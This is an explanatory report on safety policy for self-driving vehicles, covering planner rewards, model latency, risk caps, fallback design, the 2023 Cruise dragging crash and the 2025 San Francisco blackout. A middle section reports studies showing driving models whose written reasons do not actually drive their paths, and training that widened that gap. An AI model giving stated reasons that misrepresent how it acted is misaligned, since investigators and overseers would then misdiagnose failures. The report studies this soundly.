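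The closest thing to a written policy is often the reward used in a later stage of training, when the network tries different paths and receives a score for each. Nvidia's researchers first rewarded sensible reasoning and consistency between the reasoning and the path. When they added a reward for safety, the share of close encounters fell from 6.2 to 3.7 percent, while the distance from the recorded path barely changed. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the rewards and find out who approved them. But a reward only makes a behaviour more likely, so it can't replace a rule against something the vehicle must never do.

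Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems. The company told Axios that such systems couldn't meet its safety standard at its scale of operation (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that rely on them more heavily. Waymo competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the argument, though its own system also relies on large neural networks.

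Waymo adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based", so it may be harder to verify than an ordinary safety filter. A regulator would need to know which of the layer's checks are fixed and which are learned.

### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

A planner trained on ordinary traffic may misinterpret a burning car. Vision-language models, which are trained on both images and text, are more likely to interpret it correctly because their training covers a great deal of general knowledge. But Waymo says that while these models excel at reasoning about a scene, they are too slow to control a vehicle in real time and not accurate enough at spatial reasoning on their own.

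Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company combines a fast component, which merges data from cameras, lidar and radar, with a slower vision-language model, which interprets the camera images. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's path. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the fast component may not detect a reason to avoid driving past. The vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the vehicle to turn round or take another route.

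The fast component is for cases such as an object appearing from behind a parked car. In such cases, "milliseconds really matter," Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's two posts don't give figures for how long either component takes.

Nvidia publishes delays for its Alpamayo models, which write a short reason, such as "nudge left to pass the stopped truck", and then produce a path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this takes 99 milliseconds, including about 70 to write the reason. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer delay for the publicly released version on a different computer.

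| What the model produces | Computer | Delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path without a reason | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | 0.03 s | 0.4 m |
| A reason and one path | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| A reason and one path | DGX Spark | about 4 s | 56 m |
| Six reasons and six paths | DGX Spark | 13.3 s | 185 m |
| One reason and six paths, after optimisation | DGX Spark | 4.1 s | 57 m |

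The table shows that a delay figure applies only to a particular model on particular hardware, so a policy should rely only on delays measured in the vehicle itself. The table doesn't show that Nvidia's figure is wrong, because the set-ups differ in more than the computer.

The longest delay matters more than the average. Alpamayo is allowed to generate up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Jeon and colleagues never saw it generate more than 20, but at the speed they measured, 256 would take 25 seconds. They note that a lower limit would guarantee a shorter delay but might weaken the reasoning. Whatever the limit, the vehicle must be able to act before the slow model finishes. For this reason, according to Jeon and colleagues, developers often run such models alongside a lighter, faster one.

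### Which emergencies the slow part can reach

A model that takes four seconds to interpret a scene can't help once a child has run into the road, because by then the vehicle will have stopped or hit her. Even in an emergency that lasts eight seconds, the model's output would arrive halfway through and describe the scene as it was at the start. A model that takes a tenth of a second could contribute to the decision in either emergency, though it would use up part of the time left before the vehicle must brake.

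Slow reasoning is better suited to police signals, fires, floods and confusing roadworks, where the vehicle can slow down while it waits for an answer. It could also help before a sudden emergency begins. In Santa Monica, a slow model could not have helped once the girl emerged from behind the SUV, but the crossing guard, the other children and the double-parked cars were already there. At 17 mph, a vehicle covers about 30 metres in four seconds, so a model that began to interpret the street 50 metres earlier could have prompted the planner to slow down in time.

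The policy should therefore specify what the slow part may change and how long its answer remains valid. It could let the slow part lower the vehicle's speed at any time but never approve a swerve, because a late warning wastes only a little time, while late permission to enter the next lane may cause a crash. An answer about a police officer's signal should expire as soon as the officer moves.

The gains from reasoning are also modest so far. Alpamayo-R1 left the drivable area in 11 percent of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17 percent for a version trained to produce only paths. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 percent, but that difference could easily be due to chance, given an uncertainty of two to three percentage points. The distance driven between events that were the vehicle's fault hardly changed.

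### Whether the stated reasons produce the driving

When a planner makes a choice that no policy covered, an investigator can use its written reason, such as "slowing for the pedestrian," to explain the choice only if that reason influenced the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some models produce the text and the path separately from the same images, so neither depends on the other.

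In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models whose paths are supposed to depend on their reasoning. They kept the images the same, changed the reason a model had written, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and let the model produce a new path. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to rule out changes caused by wording alone, then compared what remained with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

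For AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path only about 3 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16 percent as much. These models seem to depend on having some text, but very little on what it says. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, though even the most effective edit moved its path only 19 percent as much as blanking the cameras.

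The researchers also checked whether the unedited models' paths matched their descriptions. AutoVLA's path ended on the described side in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The test is crude, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right may still end up on the right. The two models' descriptions may also have referred to different manoeuvres, since AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart and Alpamayo-1.5's only a centimetre apart.

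The most instructive results are for AutoVLA, which nearly always goes where its generated text indicates, even though editing that text hardly changes where it goes. The most likely explanation is that the images determine both the text and the path. If an investigator found that a vehicle's text matched its actions, that wouldn't prove the text explained the actions.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about cause and effect, such as whether a vehicle would still have moved off if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered well did not reliably produce more accurate paths, so a company can't use good answers about a scene as evidence of good driving, or the reverse.

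Training can even widen the gap between a model's reasons and its paths. When Nvidia rewarded a model only for the quality of its reasoning, its reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the consistency between its reasons and its paths fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised consistency to 0.85. But consistency is easier to reward than influence, and AutoVLA shows that a model's reasons can match its paths without influencing them much.

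After a crash, an inaccurate written reason can mislead investigators about what to fix. Suppose a vehicle hits a cyclist after writing "lane clear, keep speed". An investigator who trusts the text will conclude that the vehicle failed to detect the cyclist and ask for better detection. If the vehicle did detect her but its planner had learned to pass too close, better detection won't prevent the next crash.

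Researchers are trying several remedies. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) adds a reward for faithful reasoning, judged by a second trained model. It trains on American driving scenarios and tests on about 20,000 German ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training examples from a rule-based planner, whose internal record shows which constraints and safety checks determined each path. The record gives the planner's actual reasons, but a network that learns to imitate the planner may still reach the same path in another way.

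*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) presents a design that an investigator could check more easily. A vision-language model outputs facts about the scene, and the planner receives them as explicit constraints. Engineers can remove one constraint, rerun the scene and see whether the path changes.

### Banned inputs and a cap on risk

The ban on ranking people by personal features limits what the planner may consider. In a risk-based planner, engineers can enforce it by leaving these features out of the harm formula. But an end-to-end planner works from camera images, which inevitably show people's apparent age and sex. If a single network does everything, engineers also can't give an age estimate only to the part that predicts movement.

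The company then has to test for the effect. It could take scenes in which the vehicle can't avoid everyone, replace an elderly pedestrian with a young one in the images, and check whether the vehicle's path shifts. Manalu and colleagues used a similar method to remove objects from scenes, and people rated the quality of the edited images 4.6 out of 5. The test scenes should leave the pedestrian no time to move. Otherwise, the path may shift for a legitimate reason, because the planner predicts that a younger person will jump aside faster.

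A cap on the risk to any one person limits what the planner may do with the inputs it is permitted to use. On the icy street, a cap of 0.015 would rule out passing close to the cyclist, even for a planner that otherwise minimises total risk. A cap of 0.010 would rule out both paths, so the policy also needs a rule for when no path complies. In that case, Geisslinger's planner disregards comfort and progress. In everyday traffic, the cap would more often make the vehicle wait behind a cyclist instead of overtaking.

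A cap on the risk of each manoeuvre doesn't limit the total risk that repeated manoeuvres impose on one person. Suppose the cap is one in a million, and 400 vehicles a day overtake a woman who cycles to work 250 days a year. If every vehicle used its full allowance, her risk over the year would be almost 10 percent. The company therefore needs a second, much lower limit on the average risk its fleet imposes.

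### Handing over to a fixed rule, and keeping a record

Onboard judgement should give way to a fixed rule, usually braking in the lane, when the planner no longer has a sound basis for choosing. A policy could list conditions such as these:

- The classification of an object in or near the path keeps changing.
- Every path exceeds the cap on risk.
- The choice depends on an answer from the slow model that hasn't arrived in time.
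- The scene is unlike anything in the planner's training or tests.

An emergency rule has to work from wherever the vehicle is when the rule applies. A vehicle already halfway into the next lane can't brake in its original lane, so the policy needs to set a point after which the vehicle completes the lane change.

Each condition for handing over control also needs a test for false alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitoring, while the vehicle drives, whether its path matches its stated reason. If Alpamayo-1.5 behaved on the road as it did in the test by Manalu and colleagues, a monitor that compared only left and right and handed over control at every mismatch would interrupt it in more than half of the scenes in which it named a direction.

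As for the record, the company should keep enough to repeat the decision, because rerunning it with one thing changed is the best way to find out what mattered. That means the sensor data, the exact software version and any random numbers the planner used. Alpamayo, for instance, starts from a random sequence of actions and refines it, so the same images can lead to different paths. The record should also include:

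- each person's estimated risk on the chosen path and on the best path the planner rejected
- the weights and caps in force, and any limit that changed the choice
- when the slow model's answer arrived, and whether the planner used it

An end-to-end planner that produces a single path has no rejected path to record. A company that wants to be able to explain its vehicle's choices should consider this when choosing a planner.

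### Whether a cap on risk is arbitrary

No calculation shows that a cap should be 0.015 rather than 0.014 or 0.016. A critic could say that such a number only makes a guess look precise, and that a vehicle might choose a worse path because a better one slightly exceeded the cap.

Geisslinger and colleagues compare the cap to a speed limit. A limit of 50 km/h is also a compromise between danger and traffic flow, and nobody can prove that 49 would be wrong, but drivers benefit from having one limit that everybody knows and can argue about. Without a cap, a planner that trades risk against delay still accepts some level of risk to a cyclist, but that level is hidden in the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest starting from the safety of human drivers and requiring vehicles to be considerably safer, because people will expect it.

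The comparison with speed limits is weaker on measurement. A police officer can measure a car's speed with a radar gun, and the same reading means the same thing for any car. A risk of 0.015 is one program's estimate. Another manufacturer's software might estimate 0.005 for the same manoeuvre, so its cars could drive closer to cyclists under the same cap.

A regulator can translate the cap on risk into limits an inspector can measure, such as the speed and distance at which a vehicle may pass a cyclist, and test every manufacturer's vehicle in the same scenes. For situations too varied for such limits, it could require the manufacturer to compare its risk estimates with its fleet's actual collisions and near misses. If the vehicles hit cyclists three times as often as the software predicts, the estimates are too low and the vehicles have been exceeding the cap.

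## Choosing how the vehicle stops when it cannot go on

When a sensor fails, fog sets in or the vehicle has just hit something, the automated driving system (ADS) has to carry out its fallback and reach a mitigated risk condition. People have to decide beforehand how fast the vehicle should stop and how far it may travel before stopping.

### Four ways to stop

A vehicle can brake hard where it is, slow down gently in its lane, pull over, or drive on to a safer place. Each option takes longer than the one before it and needs more of the vehicle to be working.

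| Fallback | What must still work | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in the lane | Brakes, and enough steering to keep straight | People in vehicles close behind, and passengers who are standing or unbelted |
| Slow down gently in the lane | The same, plus a view of the road ahead for several seconds | Anyone ahead whom the ADS fails to detect, then drivers who come up from behind |
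| Pull over | Steering, an accurate map and position, and sensors to the side and rear | Cyclists and people near the kerb |
| Drive on to a safer place | Almost everything, for up to a few minutes | Everyone along the route, if the fault is worse than it seems |

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h stops in 12 metres and less than two seconds if it brakes at 8 m/s², or in 48 metres and seven seconds if it brakes at 2 m/s². Driving on to a gap at the kerb 150 metres ahead takes more than ten seconds.

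Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used a scale of five "degraded states". In state 1, the vehicle had a harmless fault and kept working until the end of the day. In state 2, it had a fault it could tolerate, so it finished its trip under stricter limits and went back for repair. In state 3, it pulled over. In state 4, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. In state 5, it had completely lost its main driving system and stopped quickly in its lane.

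The scale measures how well a vehicle can drive, and it makes sense that a vehicle should travel less far the less it can do. But a vehicle in perfect working order may still have to stay exactly where it is.

### Where stopping is dangerous

A driver approaching a vehicle stopped in a live motorway lane at 110 km/h needs 104 metres to stop, assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s². Looking down for two seconds first increases that distance to 165 metres. Stopping in the lane protects anyone ahead whom a faulty vehicle might hit, but it endangers the vehicle's passengers and the driver behind.

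A train usually can't stop in time to avoid a vehicle on a level crossing, so even a badly damaged vehicle should try to get off the tracks. In a tunnel, a stopped vehicle leaves its passengers with few ways out and can hold up rescuers, though driving on is worse if there is a fire ahead. Floodwater may rise around a car that stays put, and backing out requires working rear sensors.

A stopped vehicle can also endanger someone who is nowhere near it, as when a Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance in Austin. Cruise's vehicles drew complaints about stranding almost from the start of their service in 2022, and accusations of interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive.

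Many of these problems are easier to prevent than to solve on the spot. A vehicle can wait to enter a level crossing until there is room for it on the far side, and one with a minor fault can take a route that avoids tunnels. Engineers can also mark stretches of the map where the vehicle should stop only if it can't move.

### What the UN guidance leaves open

The UN rules of 2026, including Regulation No. 185, set out when an ADS must reach a mitigated risk condition, but the experts writing the accompanying guidance had trouble explaining how. In a paper of April 30, 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they proposed leaving out an explanation of fallback until the next phase of work. The group hadn't fully explored how fallback would differ between ADSF-1 features, which need a fallback user, and ADSF-2 features, which don't, and they preferred not to speculate.

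If a car with a fallback user stops in its lane, the user is at risk from the traffic behind but may be able to drive the car away. An empty robotaxi has no occupants at risk, but it may block the lane until somebody comes to move it.

A later proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would fill the gap with an earlier text, leaving out one paragraph because of the April paper. According to this text, the rules don't specify how a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition or what the final state looks like. The vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. A manufacturer still has to choose between the text's examples, which are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

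The guidance is not final. The UN's vehicle forum is due to consider a revised version in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that final drafts from the next phase of work on the rules themselves are due by January 2029.

A fallback can go badly even if the vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition. SAE pointed out in another April paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that the duty to report a failed fallback doesn't cover a vehicle that gets into conflicts on the way to its stop, or one that stops in an "unsafe place", a term the rules don't define. A company should count both kinds of case itself. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise vehicle injured a woman while carrying out its fallback.

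### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at Fifth and Market Streets. Their light had just turned green when a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

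Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an independent analysis, combined the two firms' timelines.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph and speeding up |
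| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi has reached about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi is 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The ADS sends commands to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the ADS records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
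| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her underneath at up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the vehicle's movement |
| 5.8 | The ADS enters a degraded state and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that the first impact might have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. But the robotaxi's cameras recorded that collision when the robotaxi was still about 23 metres from where it would hit her. Even with half a second to react, it could have stopped short of that point by braking at less than 2 m/s². Koopman also disagrees with Exponent, but relies on Exponent's calculation that the robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had sent a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact. This argument is weaker because she landed at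 that moment, which would have left no time to detect her.

The robotaxi didn't slow down because its software checked only whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path. The software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not check for one.

Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and then need more than a second to brake. But it found that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

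The robotaxi drove on after a twentieth of a second. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the vehicle was already pulling over by then. Cruise had programmed its vehicles to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. According to Luu's notes on the legal report, this one stopped sooner only because the spinning wheel made the software diagnose a failed wheel-speed sensor. The ADS never recognised that a person was underneath the vehicle.

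By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees played or tried to play the full video to regulators and waited for questions instead of mentioning the dragging themselves. Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. Engineers asked whether to ground the fleet, but executives kept it in service with the same fallback. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". On October 24, California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers.

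### Whether perception or the policy failed

The software located the impact using its tracking of objects from just before the collision. At that moment, the robotaxi's own body hid all but the woman's raised leg from its lidar, so the software placed her beside the vehicle. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout, but the ADS detected them only briefly and never identified them.

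Under Cruise's policy, the location of the impact determined how the vehicle stopped. After a frontal impact with a person, it would have made an emergency stop. Because it misclassified the collision as a side impact, it had to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop.

Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, so the failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage. The policy therefore allowed the vehicle to move off after hitting what it was programmed to treat as a person, as long as the impact seemed to be on the side. A Cruise employee preparing for a meeting with NHTSA planned to explain the pullover as the designed response to a minor collision.

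The vehicle would have stayed still with the correct location, and probably also with a correct map. But engineers can expect both kinds of error, especially just after a crash, when sensors may be damaged and a person may be too close for them to detect. A sound policy would have protected somebody under the wheels without needing both the location and the map to be right.

Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic influenced such design decisions. That is plausible, though the reports don't establish it. But pulling over helped little here, because the vehicle was already beside the bike lane at the edge of the road.

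### Would a rule to stay still have done better?

Suppose the policy had required the vehicle to stop after any contact with a person and stay where it was until a human allowed it to move. In San Francisco, the vehicle would still have hit the woman and run over her, but it would not have dragged her. This rule depends on fewer facts than Cruise's policy did. The ADS must detect a contact and treat the object as a possible person, and Cruise's system did both.

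Cruise, which has since ceased operations, made a similar change. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles and claimed to NHTSA that with the update, the vehicle "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident".

The rule would rarely have held up traffic. NHTSA reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians and found that five involved a collision. Even if each had blocked a lane for an hour, the total delay would have been five hours. The total grows if the vehicle also stays put whenever it hits something it can't identify, such as a plastic crate or a traffic cone, and grows further if a whole fleet stalls and has to wait for remote help.

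In some places, staying still after hitting someone would be worse than moving. For illustration, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the person is under the vehicle, and that moving would then be about as harmful as another vehicle crashing into it. Suppose also that the chance of such a crash during a one-minute wait is 0.1 percent on a city street and 2 percent on a motorway at night. Staying still is then better in both places. If a camera under the vehicle cut the chance that the person is there to 1 percent, moving would be better on the motorway but not in the city.

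The rule should have exceptions for fire, an approaching train and rising water, which can make waiting far more dangerous than that. An absolute rule would also strand a passenger whom someone was trying to drag out of the car, because the attacker could keep it from moving just by touching it. An exception for attacks is harder to write, because the person in the way might instead be trying to help a victim. It seems better to leave that decision to remote staff who can see and hear what is happening.

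Koopman proposes that after a collision the vehicle should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under the vehicle. The second condition is right for almost every street but too strict for a level crossing with a train coming, where waiting for certainty could kill everyone involved.

If the vehicle must move, it should go slowly and no further than necessary, and treat any unexpected resistance as a reason to stop. The Cruise vehicle took five seconds to stop after its wheel began to spin. Police officers may also tell a vehicle to move, and an officer standing beside it can at least look underneath first. A draft of the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists stopping after a collision and moving out of the way as examples of police instructions.

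### A decision tree for fallback

The decision tree below checks for contact with a person first, so that the vehicle can't start searching for a better stopping place while someone may be under the wheels. The time budgets are examples, and the right values depend on speed and the vehicle's sensors.

| Question | Time budget | Sensors and data needed | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Might the vehicle have hit a person? | A fraction of a second | Collision sensors, wheel speeds and cameras. It needn't identify the object | Yes: stop and stay until a human being allows it to move, unless staying is likely to kill someone. No: go to 2 |
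| 2. Can the ADS still detect what is ahead and control the vehicle? | One or two seconds, before its last picture of the road is out of date | Checks on the brakes and steering, and at least one reliable forward sensor | No: brake in the lane. Yes: slow down and go to 3 |
| 3. Would stopping here put anyone in serious danger? | A few seconds | A map, rear sensors, and detection of rails, water, smoke and sirens | No: pull over if the kerb is clear, or else stop gently in the lane. Yes: go to 4 |
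| 4. Can the vehicle reach a safer place before the fault is likely to get worse? | Tens of seconds to a few minutes | Position, map, side and rear sensors, and an estimate of how the fault will develop | Yes: drive there slowly. No: stop at the least dangerous point within reach |

The ADS should return to question 1 whenever something changes. If it can't determine the answer to question 1, it should assume yes. If the answer to question 2 is in doubt, it should assume no, because a vehicle that keeps moving when it can't detect the road may drive into someone at speed.

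In an invented case, a robotaxi with one passenger is travelling at 80 km/h at night on an urban motorway without a shoulder when its forward lidar fails. The vehicle hasn't hit anything, so the ADS moves on to question 2. The brakes and steering work, and a camera still gives a reliable view of the road 40 metres ahead. If the vehicle needs half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 69 km/h or less. It therefore slows to 60 km/h, from which it can stop in about 32 metres.

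The answer to question 3 is yes, because stopping would leave the passenger in a live lane in the dark. An exit to a quiet street is 600 metres ahead, about 36 seconds away. The answer to question 4 depends on why the lidar failed. If only the lidar is broken and the camera has its own power supply, a second failure within 36 seconds is unlikely, and the vehicle should drive to the exit with its hazard lights on. If both share a power supply that has started to flicker, the camera could also fail before the vehicle reaches the exit, so the ADS should stop at the least dangerous point it can reach immediately.

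If the camera also fails 200 metres before the exit, the answer to question 2 changes to no, and the vehicle has to brake in its lane even though that lane is dangerous. If it responds within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 38 metres, just within the 40 metres that the camera last showed to be clear. If it had kept driving at 80 km/h after the first fault, it would have needed 66 metres to stop and would have driven the last 26 without knowing whether the lane was clear.

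## Bringing in remote staff and first responders

A fallback leaves the vehicle stopped, sometimes in a place where it can't stay for long. Somebody then has to find out why it stopped and get it moving again. That may be an employee thousands of miles away or a firefighter who finds the vehicle in front of her fire engine. Both have other work to do, so an emergency policy also has to specify what the vehicle does while it waits.

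### What remote staff can do

Once a vehicle is stable, remote staff can tell it whether a traffic light is broken, suggest a way around a fallen branch or allow it to move after a collision. They can also talk to passengers and order a tow truck. They can't help with sudden dangers, such as a cyclist who swerves.

Companies give their remote staff different powers. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these powers in February 2026. Aurora, a lorry company, replied that its staff can only offer information and advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla replied that its staff can drive the car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. This is remote driving rather than remote assistance. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped vehicle to move from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside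 training.

Waymo's reply describes how the company handles an ordinary request:

1. The ADS encounters something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when it could proceed confidently.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent with a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The ADS compares the answer with the current scene, then follows, delays or rejects it.
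5. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next question, usually from another vehicle.

The ADS controls the vehicle throughout. According to Waymo, it resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. Answers take "a matter of seconds" on average.

All seven companies rely on something like the fourth step to protect against bad advice, but it has failed at least once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave the vehicle incorrect information. The check should work well when an agent suggests a path that leads into a cyclist, because the sensors can detect the cyclist. It is weaker when the agent gets a fact wrong, because the vehicle may have requested help precisely because it couldn't establish that fact.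 A policy should therefore list what an agent may not overrule, such as a school bus's stop sign that the vehicle has already detected.

### Where the staff are and how fast they answer

On February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the people who guide its vehicles work in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey called this "completely unacceptable", according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, which describes remote assistance itself as neither new nor especially interesting.

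Waymo wrote in its letter two weeks later that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two Philippine cities. A specialised team, based only in the United States, handles collisions and talks to the police.

A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a vehicle and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. Markey's office considers this difference a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents don't drive the cars. At 25 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres in the extra tenth of a second, while a car waiting at a broken traffic light is stationary.

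For a stationary vehicle, the wait for an available agent matters far more than the speed of the connection. That wait depends on how often vehicles ask for help, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Outsiders therefore can't work out how close a company is to running out of available agents.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo vehicles stopped before intersections with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them.

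A Waymo vehicle treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and that the check had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 5 p.m., their requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers slowed down. Vehicles waiting for an answer stayed where they were. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

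The company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some delays from ordinary congestion. Over 96 percent ended when the vehicle drove on by itself. At most 829 vehicles made these stops, though several accounts misreported the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments as well. It describes three cases in which a Waymo vehicle hindered the fire department:

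- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled vehicle on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A vehicle fully blocked Grant Avenue while crews were heading to a fire nearby. The city had sent companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m., and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

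Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call took 53 minutes. The company had some warning of this problem, because dispatchers had made five calls during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

The city linked 42 reported incidents to autonomous vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, a step that stops new trips but doesn't remove cars that are already stuck.

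Waymo knew of two vehicles that first responders had moved, while the city counted at least four and believes its staff left others unrecorded because they put emergency work before paperwork. The larger disagreement is about what should follow. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for it to address. The city wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. That seems the better conclusion, because the failure appeared only at a large scale.

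### Why a cautious rule can fail for a fleet

It is sensible for a single car to check with a remote agent before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out. The check may prevent a crash and takes a few seconds if an agent is free. But a blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to check, so cars may have to wait longer for an agent.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff, and each request for help takes one staff member a minute. The staff can handle 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car sends a request once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour. The staff are busy 42 percent of the time, and a car rarely waits.

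Then the power fails, and every car needs help after ten minutes of driving. At first, the cars send 100 requests a minute. The staff can answer 20, so the queue grows by 80 cars a minute. It doesn't grow for ever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. Once the queue has settled, the staff need 50 minutes to get through the whole fleet:

time from one request to the next = 1,000 cars ÷ 20 requests a minute = 50 minutes

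During those 50 minutes, each car drives for ten and receives help for one. It spends the rest waiting:

wait = 50 − 10 − 1 = 39 minutes

With a staff that would have looked more than adequate the day before, each car therefore stands still for 40 minutes after every ten minutes of driving. At any moment, 200 cars are moving, 20 are receiving help and 780 are waiting, some of them in front of ambulances.

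The example also suggests why Waymo's vehicles could seem to cope for hours before the trouble began. Almost no queue forms while requests stay below what the staff can handle, but a modest further rise can then produce long waits. Germany's technical supervisors, who approve exceptions to traffic rules, could face a similar queue if a storm brought down trees across a city.

### Comparing the remedies

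The same calculation gives an estimate for each remedy. It leaves out random bunching of requests, which would add short waits even where the table shows almost none.

| Change | Wait per request | Cars moving at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 minutes | 200 |
| 40 staff | 14 minutes | 400 |
| 100 staff | Almost none | About 910 |
| Half as many requests | 29 minutes | 400 |
| A tenth as many requests | Almost none | About 990 |
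| Cars may cross after two minutes without an answer | At most 2 minutes | About 820 |
| Only 200 cars in service | Almost none | About 180 |

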